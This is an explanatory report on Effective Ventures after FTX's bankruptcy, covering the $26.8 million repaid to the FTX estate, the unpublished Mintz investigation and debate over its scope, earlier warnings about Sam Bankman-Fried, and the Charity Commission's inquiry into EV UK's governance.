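# Effective Ventures after FTX: the Mintz investigation, the Charity Commission inquiry, the board changes and the winding-down

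## What Effective Ventures was, and the FTX money it received and repaid

Effective Ventures (EV) was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed many of the best-known organisations in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Its projects included 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers; Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity; and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and online forum. In 2022 the two charities received about $26.8 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its philanthropic arm, the FTX Foundation. FTX went bankrupt that November, and EV eventually paid an equal sum to the FTX estate, which recovers money for the bankrupt companies' creditors. In the meantime, a law firm investigated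 what people at EV had known about the fraud at FTX, the charity regulator for England and Wales opened a formal inquiry, and the boards of both charities decided to part with their projects and wind the charities down.

### Two charities and a dozen projects

EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, under the name Centre for Effective Altruism. The British company was formed in February 2012 and became a registered charity that November, according to the Charity Commission's report on the affair, *Charity Inquiry* (2024). A project inside the umbrella later came to use the same name, which caused a good deal of confusion. In August 2022 the umbrella renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation, and it added "(UK)" the following February. Its American affiliate, Centre for Effective Altruism USA, Inc., became Effective Ventures Foundation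 USA, Inc. The two are called EV UK and EV US for short, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now means only the project.

Over the years EV became a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects inside its own legal entity, employs their staff and holds their money. A new project could hire people and take tax-deductible donations in the UK and the US without founding a charity in either, and it shared EV's finance and legal staff with the other projects. By November 2022 EV also housed the grant-maker EA Funds, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Forethought Foundation (research on global priorities), Longview Philanthropy (advice to large donors), BlueDot Impact (online courses), Non-Trivial (a fellowship for teenagers), the magazine *Asterisk* and three independent researchers. It also ran a conference venue, Wytham Abbey, which EV UK had bought that April for about £15 million.

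None of these projects was a separate legal entity. 80,000 Hours had a director, a budget and a public name, but EV UK or EV US employed its staff, signed its contracts and held its money. EV's bookkeepers tracked each project's donations in a separate fund, but any legal claim had to be made against EV UK or EV US. A claim to recover an FTX gift to Longview, for example, would be against EV US, which also held money for Giving What We Can and published *Asterisk*. The projects shared less formal risks too. After the collapse, EV's lawyers warned that public statements carried legal risk, and EV made the staff of every project get clearance for public statements about FTX, even if their work had nothing to do with it. EV had no policy for handling a project that endangered the others.

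On 1 July 2021 EV UK became the sole member of EV US, a position much like that of a parent company. It gave this up only on 7 December 2022, four weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2022 combines both charities. The report for the year to June 2023 covers EV UK alone, and the auditor, Crowe, qualified its opinion on that point because EV UK had still controlled EV US for the first five months of the year.

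The combined accounts show £140.1 million in grants and donations, but £27.8 million of this was assets that the American charity already owned, which EV UK had to book as a gift when it took control. The remaining £112.3 million was new donations and grants, mostly from individuals and from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. EV UK's own income rose from £18.6 million to £55.7 million in a single year.

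### The ties to FTX, and EV's condition when it fell

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November 2022. A jury later convicted him on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy, according to *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024), a report by Civil Society, a British news service for charities. FTX financed the FTX Foundation, which created a grant-making fund called the Future Fund.

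Two of EV UK's trustees, the board members legally responsible for running the charity, also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Beckstead also sat on the board of EV US, and the foundation was a major donor to both charities.

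*Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, the news organisation ProPublica's collection of the American charity's tax filings, lists Bankman-Fried as treasurer from 2013 to 2015, when the charity was tiny, then as a board member up to 2018, and as a former board member in 2019. He had therefore left the board well before the gifts of 2022.

EV was poorly prepared for a crisis. Neither charity had a chief executive. Volunteer board members made the executive decisions and divided their time among a dozen projects, whose combined budgets exceeded $100 million. One in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022, covered every project that operated in Britain, and EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. Board members had begun to discuss reforms before November 2022 but had carried out few of them.

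In 2022 some EV projects spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet transferred. The payments went through because the projects were in effect drawing on EV's unrestricted funds, which donors had given without tying them to a purpose and which EV had not committed to any of those projects. When FTX collapsed, the promised grants could no longer come, and EV was left with the shortfall. EV also had no clear procedure for a project that had used up its own allocation. It has since required projects to keep enough cash to close in an orderly way if their funding stops.

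EV UK responded within days, appointing Howie Lempel as interim chief executive on 16 November. It also set aside the FTX money it held and, on 19 November, sent the Charity Commission a serious incident report. By 2 December its trustees had told the Commission that Beckstead and MacAskill were "non-participating" trustees, excluded from all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. Recusal is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but it leaves a small board with few people to make decisions. Judging by the list of trustees in the 2022 accounts, three of the five (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel) were left to manage the largest crisis in EV UK's history. EV US appointed Zach Robinson as its interim chief executive in January 2023. From then on, two full-time executives could settle matters that had previously needed seven board members.

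### The settlements with the FTX estate

A charity may have to return a gift that it accepted in good faith. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a bankrupt estate recover, or "claw back", money that the debtor handed over while it was insolvent and for which it received less than fair value. The reasoning is that an insolvent company's money should go to its creditors, in this case largely the customers of the exchange, so the company was not free to give it away. A donor receives less than fair value almost by definition. Good faith protects a recipient only to the extent that it gave something of value in exchange, and a charity normally gives nothing. The estate therefore did not need to show that anyone at EV knew of the fraud. A charity can usefully dispute whether the donor was already insolvent and whether the gift is too old. The federal statute covers gifts made within two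 years before the bankruptcy filing, and the state laws that an estate can also use commonly cover four.

For gifts made in 2022, months before the filing, the first of these arguments looked weak and the second was hopeless. EV UK settled in November 2023 and received in return a general release from all possible claims by the estate, as Effective Ventures recorded in the 2023 accounts. In the same month, FTX asked the Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve an agreement under which EV US would pay more than $22.5 million, according to Cameron (2023), *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, in the legal news service Law360.

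EV announced both settlements in December 2023 and gave only their combined value, $26,786,503, which equalled everything the charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission later reported that EV UK's share was $4,246,503.16, which EV UK had entered in its accounts as £3,340,021. Subtracting that share from the total leaves $22,540,000 for EV US, to the nearest dollar. The Commission took no part in the negotiations, and EV UK told it about the settlement afterwards.

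That remainder matches the court papers. In a thread about the filing started by Habryka, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who had gone through it gave the figure for 2022 as $22.54 million. The commenter also found that FTX's side had transferred about $2.7 million more to the American charity in 2018 and 2019, which EV's announcement had left out. The estate in effect gave up its claim to this older money in exchange for all of the 2022 money. The commenter, relying partly on memory of the law, thought that EV US would probably have won a fight over the 2018 gifts, because they were more than four years old at the time of the filing and it would have been much harder to prove that Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, was already insolvent in 2018. On this reading, EV US saw no workable defence for the 2022 gifts and gave them up to settle the claims on the rest. That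 is an informed guess at its motives, since EV declined to comment while the court was considering the agreement.

In the filing, the estate's lawyers also told the court that suing many small recipients of EV US grants made with FTX money would not be worth the cost, and that those people and organisations might have defences that EV US lacked.

Another charity settled with the FTX estate for less than it had received. *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reported the estate's October 2024 settlement with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Two former FTX executives, Nishad Singh and Caroline Ellison, had given the foundation 434,500 of FTX's FTT tokens in December 2021. According to CryptoSlate, which cited the court filing, the foundation had sold some of the tokens for $13.6 million and paid out $5 million of the proceeds in grants.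 It agreed to return about $8.57 million and its remaining tokens, less fees. That was roughly what it still had, whereas EV repaid everything it had received in 2022. The cases also differ because the foundation's donors were individuals who gave tokens whose price later collapsed, but the comparison suggests that EV paid a lot of money for certainty.

The FTX money was a larger share of income for EV US than for EV UK. EV UK's £3.34 million was about 6 per cent of its income for the year to June 2022, while EV US's $22.54 million was close to 30 per cent of the $75.8 million in revenue it reported for the same year. These comparisons are rough because the gifts fell in the calendar year and the accounts run from July to June. According to ProPublica, EV US's liabilities rose from $1.3 million in June 2022 to $36.3 million in June 2023, then fell to $5.1 million a year later. A provision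 for the FTX claim would explain much, but not all, of that swing.

Effective Ventures also disclosed a much smaller figure in its 2022 accounts, £1,478,708 in donations from the FTX Foundation, which it reported because one trustee was also the foundation's chief executive. This figure does not show the full scale of FTX's support because it stops at June 2022, leaves out anything that came directly from FTX companies, and seems from its wording to cover only EV UK.

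According to the forum commenter's summary of the filing, most of the 2022 money at EV US was meant for CEA and Longview. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students that left EV soon afterwards, accounted for $2.5 million. Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, accounted for about $750,000 each. None of these projects had to raise the money for the repayment. EV replied in Habryka's thread that it had already secured the funding, that new donations would not go towards the settlement, and that it would not use money previously given to a specific project unless that money had come from FTX.

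Robinson later said, in a statement quoted by Civil Society, that every dollar had either come from FTX in the first place or been "allocated to pay the settlement with the knowledge and support of their original donor". EV UK still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money when FTX failed, which alone could have covered nearly all of its settlement. The other donor's money therefore probably went mainly to the American settlement. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of EV UK's funding. EV did not name the donor in its announcement or say how much of the $26.8 million the donor had provided.

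## The Mintz investigation and the dispute over what it left out

Soon after FTX collapsed, EV hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years in the New York office that went on to prosecute Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents and interviewed dozens of people. They finished in September 2023, and Zach Robinson announced the result on 13 December, in the same post as the settlements with the FTX estate. The next day Halperin (2023) publicly confirmed that Robinson had reported the result accurately. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees and took a good deal of EV staff time.

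Robinson later gave three main reasons for commissioning the investigation. EV did not know what legal action the FTX estate might take, and it wanted the facts before it had to defend itself. EV UK also wanted to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with its own problems, because the Commission looks more favourably on charities that do. Finally, EV's leaders wanted to know whether anyone at EV had taken part in wrongdoing at FTX, or had done anything else that should bar them from an influential position. The only result EV published was about crime, though this last question covered much more.

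### What the published finding settles

Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees, trustees and the leaders of sponsored projects, had known of Bankman-Fried's criminal fraud. The finding therefore covers both MacAskill and Beckstead.

Testimony from Bankman-Fried's trial, which began after Mintz had finished, supports the same conclusion. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. According to Halperin, they told the court that only the three of them and Bankman-Fried had known of the fraud. They had good reason to name anyone else they could, because, as a commenter called Jason observed under MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), cooperating witnesses can expect lighter sentences the more people they help to convict. Even EV's critics mostly accept that conclusion. One of them,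 who called for a wider inquiry in an anonymous forum post, thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader of the movement had known of the fraud or should have foreseen it.

Mintz's finding about knowledge of the fraud leaves other possibilities open, though. A trustee who knew nothing about stolen deposits could still have suspected that Bankman-Fried lied to his investors, or have heard this from Bankman-Fried's former colleagues and dismissed it. A trustee could also have suspected nothing because nobody at EV had looked closely at a donor who was giving it millions. Mintz may have examined such matters, but EV published neither the report nor the questions it had asked the firm to answer. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Mintz found ignored warnings, found none, or never looked for them.

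### The warnings

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in 2023 while Mintz was still investigating, drew on documents and interviews with seven people. It traced the warnings to a revolt at Alameda in April 2018, about a year before Bankman-Fried started FTX. At a meeting, Alameda's managers offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor performance. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused to resign, and the managers left along with roughly half of Alameda's 30 employees.

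Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was among those who left. Four people told TIME that she and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. She complained about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his taking full control of the company after promising otherwise, and his sexual relationships with subordinates. TIME also saw an email whose writer recalled raising doubts about Bankman-Fried with MacAskill and said MacAskill had dismissed them as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) had earlier reported, citing one unnamed person, that the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as EV was then called, considered allegations of unethical business practices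 at Alameda in 2018 and took no action.

None of these people had warned of the fraud at FTX. The company did not exist in April 2018, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. TIME's sources agreed that they had reported no specific crimes and had foreseen nothing on that scale. Ben West (2023), in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, likewise wrote that he and others who had quit Alameda before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of the improper dealings between the two companies. The warnings matter because they bear on whether the movement's leaders should have trusted Bankman-Fried, praised him in public and tied their organisations to his money.

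The New Yorker reported a much later warning, posted in July 2022, four months before the bankruptcy, in a private Slack channel for leaders in effective altruism. The message said that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime and that his reputation might get "much, much worse". A member of the channel told the magazine that the message had drawn little response. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing it.

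MacAskill, Beckstead and an EV spokesperson all declined to answer TIME's questions, citing the ongoing investigation. Karnofsky did not reply to the magazine. In forum comments that a user called Lizka collected as *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*, he wrote that he had had some concerns about Bankman-Fried and FTX. He had not seen them as his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with either, and he regretted taking that view. Karnofsky thought he should have asked whether effective altruism needed to distance itself from Bankman-Fried once the two were becoming so closely associated.

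MacAskill answered in April 2024 that he had heard about the split only after it happened, mostly from people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment in it. They described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and always wanting to double down, and they expected the firm to fail. When Alameda and FTX instead became worth billions, MacAskill concluded that they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. The investor most involved in the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. Former employees with old grievances traded on FTX or advised the Future Fund. Several of the people who had left or cut their investment checked a draft of MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

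This account plausibly explains how a reasonable person could come to discount old warnings, but some of its evidence is weaker than it looks. A commenter called huw objected that former critics had a strong incentive to reconcile with FTX, since staying on good terms with it meant staying close to its money. By TIME's count, the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months of 2022.

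MacAskill's account also differs from TIME's on when the warnings came and what they covered. TIME's sources placed some of the warnings before the April confrontation and remembered complaints about honesty and sexual conduct as well as bad management. MacAskill's summary mentions only bad management and recklessness. A commenter asked him whether anyone had raised ethical concerns with him, and he did not reply in that thread.

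The people who left do not all remember the dispute the same way. Another commenter understood that it was over Bankman-Fried's refusal to tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. West checked the agenda for the buyout meeting, found nothing like that, and recalled Bankman-Fried mainly as a bad boss who never prepared for their one-to-one meetings. But the document that TIME quoted explicitly accused him of lying, so at least some of the managers thought the trouble went beyond incompetence. It is still unclear how much of this they told MacAskill.

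MacAskill's treatment of Mac Aulay is also disputed. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay, told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018, while the two women were waiting in Stockholm airport. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill replied that he had no memory of threatening anyone and had since contacted the person concerned. He said that the 2018 conversation had been tense but that she did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembered it as being about something other than the split at Alameda. Mintz was well placed to test these accounts because it conducted interviews and had access to EV's messages.

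### The unpublished report and the communications policy

EV said it kept the report private because publishing it could expose people who had spoken to Mintz in confidence and could forfeit legal privilege, the right to withhold communications with lawyers from courts and opponents. The settlements had by then ended the most serious legal threat, but other people could still sue.

The same worry about lawsuits had already kept EV's staff and board members quiet, as both needed clearance for statements about FTX. EV relaxed this rule slightly in late December 2022. From February 2023, staff needed approval only for comments on EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX, and they could use some pre-approved wording. By October 2024, the rule covered only the details of the settlement, the legal implications for EV and its grantees, and EV's legal structure.

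EV was cautious partly because it did not know all the facts. It could not quickly say how much FTX money it had, because it first had to establish which charity held what, which companies counted as FTX and how much of the money its projects had spent. Legal privilege was another reason for caution. British law protects fewer communications than American law does, and Americans are more willing to sue, so a document that the two charities shared might get only the weaker British protection and still expose them to the greater risk of a lawsuit in the US. Some people at EV came to believe that their first legal advice on privilege was wrong. When they pressed their outside lawyers for reasons, they often found that the advice to stay silent was broader than necessary.

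The investigation gave MacAskill another reason not to speak publicly about FTX. He had a blog post ready to publish by March 2023, but Mintz strongly objected because his public statements might influence what other witnesses told its investigators. He recalled the firm saying that his draft came close to making it consider resigning. EV generally followed Mintz's view. Because MacAskill was recused, EV could not share its legal advice with him, so he could not judge for himself whether the risk was worth taking. He eventually spoke in April 2024, 17 months after the collapse.

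Although investigators have a sound reason to keep witnesses from hearing one another's accounts, the Mintz investigation served the public poorly. People waited more than a year for testimony that the investigation had held up, and it then produced only one published finding. Habryka made much the same complaint in a forum discussion of the reforms that followed FTX's collapse.

Robinson conceded much of this in October 2024. He wrote that the policy had "seriously worsened community sense-making" and had reduced trust in prominent people and institutions. EV had suspected all along that the rules were too strict, but nobody had time to work out where. It had underestimated how long the legal proceedings would last, had been slow to understand legal privilege, and had explained the policy badly to both the public and its own staff. Even after EV relaxed the rules, some employees stayed silent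 because they were scared or confused. He remained very unsure whether the strict policy had been a mistake overall, since it might have spared people undeserved lawsuits. Nobody outside EV can check whether it prevented any.

His defence was that people without legal training should usually follow their lawyers in a crisis. Jason's reply to MacAskill suggests that this applies less well to charities. A lawyer who tells an individual to keep quiet is probably serving that person's interests well, but a charity also has to consider the public's interest in knowing what happened, which its lawyers will tend to undervalue.

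### The case for a public investigation

Rebecca Kagan was on the board of EV US during the crisis and resigned in 2023 over disagreements about FTX. In 2024 she called for an outside investigation, with public results, into the mistakes people in effective altruism had made in dealing with FTX. She thought some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and afterwards shown no interest in reform. She described Mintz's work as narrow and mainly about EV's legal exposure. Her description carries weight because she was a board member, and it doesn't fit well with MacAskill's description on Clearer Thinking of an investigation into "the relationships between the charity and FTX".

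Rob Bensinger, a frequent writer on the forum, wanted something closer to a post-mortem, covering what happened, which decisions were unwise and what people should do differently. He found it strange that a movement which ran essay contests for criticism of itself would not pay even one investigator to study its worst disaster. When he asked insiders why nobody had done it, one cited a lack of time and several practical obstacles: law firms are badly suited to such work, old confidentiality agreements covered some of the meetings, and a court might force investigators to hand over what witnesses had told them in private. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism added that the Charity Commission's inquiry was still open, so a frank list of errors might be used against EV.

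In a post from the summer of 2024, the anonymous author wrote that Bankman-Fried had been one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours before he founded Alameda, and had given at least a tenth of all the money it raised in its first six years. He had also been director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism for about two months. None of this was improper, and the author did not claim that it was. The author complained that leaders had let such facts come out piecemeal or through journalists, and that nobody had said who read the Slack warning or what they did about it.

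Other critics drew conclusions from EV's silence. One forum commenter argued that if Mintz had cleared EV of negligence as well as knowledge, EV would surely have said so, and that its failure to do so was a bad sign. The strength of this inference depends on how likely EV would have been to publish good news. If EV would have published a favourable finding on negligence half the time and an unfavourable one never, its silence doubles the odds that the finding was unfavourable. If its lawyers would have blocked even a favourable finding nine times in ten, silence raises those odds by only about a ninth. The second case seems nearer the truth, given how cautious EV's lawyers were. The inference also assumes that Mintz considered negligence at all, which no outsider has been able to establish.

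Another commenter thought that EV deserved some credit just for hiring Mintz, since a corrupt organisation would have feared what an investigator might find and a witness might leak. The first commenter replied that perhaps 10 or 15 people had seen the report, nearly all of them insiders, and that EV's lawyers could not leak it without ruining themselves. This commenter suggested that EV could have earned more trust by publishing a list of questions at the start and promising to answer each one. The questions could have included whether anyone at EV had raised or received concerns about fraud, whether anyone had tried to silence a critic, and whether anyone had been negligent, by the normal standards of charities, in vetting Bankman-Fried as a donor. Everyone would then have known which questions, if any, EV had left unanswered. The other commenter had not considered this and agreed that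 it made sense.

### Robinson's reply

In October 2024, Robinson responded to the calls for a wider investigation. He doubted that one would restore trust by finding out who was to blame, or improve the movement's practices by studying what had gone wrong. He argued that the trial, the press and several books had already covered the story, and that anyone who still held important information had legal or reputational reasons to keep it private. An investigator could get these people to talk only by promising anonymity and leaving out detail, and the resulting report would be too vague to convince anyone. He also expected the work to be expensive and the investigator hard to choose, since sceptics would distrust someone from inside effective altruism and an outsider would struggle to understand the movement.

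Cost is the weakest of these objections. The $750,000 for Mintz and related work was less than 3 per cent of what EV paid the FTX estate, and an expense of that size is a fair reason to forgo an inquiry only if the inquiry would be futile. The objection about credibility would also apply to the Mintz investigation, in which EV relied on an outside firm to judge its people and then offered the firm's verdict to the public as grounds for confidence.

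Robinson's argument about witnesses is stronger. A private investigator cannot compel anyone to talk, and MacAskill wrote in 2024 that discussing FTX still felt like "walking through a minefield". But several of the open questions depend more on records than on witnesses. EV should know whether its trustees reviewed Bankman-Fried's conduct in 2018 or 2019, and what they concluded. It should also know what checks it ran before it took FTX's money. In February 2021, after American prosecutors had charged another cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, EV announced that an outside firm would research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Robinson wrote only that he was unsure how much effort had gone into such research before the collapse. EV could answer these questions in a few pages, without naming a confidential source and probably without drawing on Mintz's report.

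Some forum users opposed an investigation for a different reason. One argued that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so it matters little who heard which rumour, and the effort would be better spent building something more reliable. Others noted that FTX's own investors had missed the fraud despite far better access to the company. Habryka replied to the first point that studying how the rumours had failed was the best available guide to what should replace them. The second point matters less than it seems. Investors who back risky companies expect to lose money on many of them, and a loss to fraud costs them no more than any other loss, but a charity that has publicly vouched for a fraudulent donor also loses its reputation. In any case, Kagan and the anonymous author were asking why leaders had vouched for Bankman-Fried after hearing doubts about his character, and a better way of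 detecting fraud would not answer that.

Robinson wrote that EV planned no further investigation and would publish nothing more from the Mintz investigation. Nobody seems to have held the kind of public inquiry Kagan wanted since then. The Charity Commission conducted the other formal examination, to find out whether EV UK had protected itself against financial and reputational damage.

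## The Charity Commission's statutory inquiry

Unlike Mintz, the Charity Commission could order people to hand over information. It also published its conclusions. The inquiry arose from EV UK's serious incident report, the notice a charity sends the regulator when an event has caused or risks significant harm or loss. EV UK sent the report on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Commission asked for clarification, the trustees replied on 2 December, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. It announced the inquiry on 30 January 2023 and published its report on 22 May 2024, 17 months after the inquiry opened.

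### What the Commission could do, and what it did

A statutory inquiry is a formal investigation under section 46 of the Charities Act 2011. According to the Charity Commission's *Statutory inquiries into charities*, the Commission may open one if it sees signs of misconduct or mismanagement, if a charity's property is at significant risk, or if it needs to protect public confidence. Opening an inquiry is not normally a finding of wrongdoing, and trustees who cooperate can still face an inquiry. The Commission announced the EV UK inquiry in *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*. It reported no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees "at this time" but saw potential risks to the charity's assets. In *Statement On Charity Commission Inquiry Into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, Lempel accepted that the scale of FTX's collapse called for extra scrutiny and wrote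 that EV UK did not rely on FTX money for its future work.

A statutory inquiry gives the Charity Commission legal powers that it does not otherwise have. The Commission can escalate a regulatory compliance case, its lighter procedure, to an inquiry. It did this in late 2022 with Mermaids, a trans rights charity, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's guide *Charity Commission regulatory framework* (2022). The Commission usually announces an inquiry and reports the result, but does not routinely publicise ordinary cases, according to its own policy paper (Charity Commission, 2015).

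Once an inquiry is open, the Commission can suspend trustees, freeze a charity's bank accounts, appoint an interim manager and, in the worst cases, remove trustees permanently. It did none of this to EV UK. Its report lists only two kinds of action. The Commission used section 47 of the Act several times to make the trustees and various third parties answer questions in writing and supply copies of documents, and it gave the trustees formal advice under section 15(2). Section 47 also allowed it to summon people to give evidence in person, but the report lists no use of that power, so the inquiry probably relied mostly on written answers and documents.

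This was a mild outcome. When EV announced the inquiry, a forum commenter skimmed the ten oldest inquiry reports on the Commission's website. Four of the charities had closed, and in four other cases the Commission or its appointees had disqualified trustees, brought in new ones or taken similar steps. Another commenter pointed out that many published inquiries had begun with obvious wrongdoing, so they are a poor guide to what EV UK should have expected.

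The inquiry covered only EV UK, because the Commission regulates charities in England and Wales. EV US had received about 84 per cent of the FTX money that the two charities received in 2022, so the Commission examined how trustees had looked after roughly a sixth of it. EV UK had been the sole member of EV US until 12 days before the inquiry opened, but the Commission's report does not mention EV US.

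The Commission set out to establish how far EV UK's assets were at risk, whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect those assets, and how well they ran the charity, including their relationships with its funders and how they handled conflicts of interest.

### The FTX money

The Commission had only praise for how the trustees protected EV UK's assets. They ring-fenced the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money that EV UK held and obtained a Defence Against Money Laundering from the National Crime Agency.

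The defence exists because, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person who suspects that money comes from crime can commit an offence by dealing with it, which can include passing it to someone else. After FTX collapsed, anyone holding its money had grounds for suspicion, so EV UK could not safely spend the money or return it. Criminal money can also taint clean money it is mixed with, which is a good reason to set it aside quickly.

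A holder in this position can report the suspicion to the agency's financial intelligence unit and ask for a defence before acting. According to the National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025), the request must give the grounds for suspicion, describe the property and specify the transaction the holder wants to make. The agency will not choose between alternatives or give advice. If it agrees, or does not reply within seven working days, the holder can go ahead with a defence against the main money-laundering charges. If it refuses, a 31-day standstill begins, during which law enforcement can act against the money. A court can extend this period. *Circular 008/2018* (2018), a government notice, gives the same two periods, so the procedure was much the same when FTX failed.

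The defence covers only the transaction described and only money-laundering offences. It is neither official approval nor a ruling that the money is legitimate. Requests for it are common, and the agency received more than 57,000 in the 2023/24 financial year. The Commission did not disclose which transaction EV UK had specified, so the defence might have covered moving the money to a separate account, paying it to the FTX estate or something else. But by making the request, EV UK did tell the authorities of its suspicions.

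The Commission had no part in the settlement, and its praise does not cover the terms. It recorded only that the trustees had taken independent legal advice before agreeing to repay the money, and gave no opinion on whether they had paid the right amount.

### Conflicts of interest

The Commission was more critical of EV UK's governance. It found that Beckstead's and MacAskill's roles in FTX's philanthropy sometimes made it unclear whether they were acting for EV UK or for the FTX Foundation. EV UK's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff had received no formal training or guidance on what counted as a conflict or how to raise one. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, so Beckstead was not required to do so when he joined the board in July 2021.

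Even so, the Commission found no evidence that conflicts over money from the FTX Foundation had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against EV UK's interests. This is only partly reassuring, because a charity that does not ask for declarations creates few records of conflicts, managed or not. But the Commission could demand documents from third parties, and under its guidance the burden is on trustees to show that they met their duties where there is doubt. A trustee who had pushed EV UK into a bad decision for FTX's benefit would probably have left some evidence.

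The finding is also limited to the funds that EV UK received. A donor and a charity usually both want a gift to go ahead, and a trustee who works for the donor seems to be doing the charity a favour. The conflict becomes more serious when the board has to decide whether to investigate the donor, how far to rely on its promises or how warmly to endorse its founder. The Commission published no findings on how EV UK's board had handled such decisions.

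EV has since made disclosure routine. According to its 2023 accounts, new trustees must read the conflicts policy and sign a declaration of interests covering investments, gifts, hospitality and close relationships with people at EV. The legal team keeps a register, and every board meeting opens with a request to disclose conflicts. Staff must also report personal relationships that affect hiring, grants or management.

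Robinson wrote in October 2024 that board members had previously felt little encouragement to suggest that a colleague step aside, but now recused themselves so readily that he worried about losing useful opinions and votes. The reforms did not end dual roles, though. Robinson was chief executive of both EV US and CEA, one of its projects, and relied on disclosure and recusal when their interests diverged.

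### Financial controls and donor checks

EV UK had financial policies, but the Commission found that the charity had neither followed them nor reviewed them regularly as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022, the year its income tripled.

Effective Ventures reported in its accounts that four restricted funds, which hold money given for particular purposes, were in deficit in June 2022. Two belonged to research institutes whose office move had cost more than expected, and the other two deficits were due to bookkeeping or timing. A year later four funds were in deficit. The largest deficit, £1.4 million, was in the Atlas Fellowship's fund, and EV UK covered it from its unrestricted money.

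After FTX collapsed, EV hired more experienced finance staff, improved its budgeting and clarified when projects could spend money. In early 2023 EV UK adopted a formal scheme of delegation, which sets out the powers the board passes to the chief executive and project leaders. EV also hired a full-time legal team. The Commission was satisfied that EV UK had remedied its weak financial control. But five months later, Robinson wrote that EV was still making improvements its auditors had identified, such as more and better reconciliations (checks of one set of records against another).

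EV UK also missed a filing deadline during the inquiry. Charities must file their accounts within ten months of their year-end, according to *Statutory inquiry into charity for repeat failure to file accounts*, an article by the law firm Withers. EV UK's accounts for the year to June 2022 were therefore due on 30 April 2023, but the Charity Commission received them on 6 October, 159 days late, according to its *Accounts and annual returns*. A commenter in the forum thread *Why have CEA Effective Ventures Foundation not filed* understood that EV had an extension to 30 June, but EV missed that date too. The auditor signed the accounts on 24 August, so the last six weeks of the delay came after the audit. The Commission's inquiry report does not mention the late filing. EV UK filed its next two sets of accounts on time.

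The Commission made no finding on how EV UK had vetted FTX as a donor, but EV changed its donor checks. It now checks the background of everyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. The threshold EV announced in 2021 was lower, at $20,000 a year, so any improvement must come from more thorough and consistent checks. EV also keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept. At least one project has decided not to approach a potential donor because of the new process.

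These checks would probably not have uncovered the fraud at FTX. EV's commercial screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct, so it can easily miss someone who has not yet been caught. Robinson thought that detecting the fraud would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. But EV also now gives more weight to judgments of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. The new policy might therefore have made EV hesitate to take Bankman-Fried's money if someone had told the people doing the checks that Alameda's managers had accused him of dishonesty in 2018.

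### The second incident report

On 12 February 2023 the trustees sent the Commission another serious incident report, after learning of a historic safeguarding incident involving a former trustee, from before that person joined the board. The Commission did not name the person. Robinson later wrote that EV had revised its anti-harassment policies because of allegations of sexual misconduct against Owen Cotton-Barratt, and that a law firm's independent investigation had provided evidence of misconduct. Cotton-Barratt had resigned as a trustee on 11 February.

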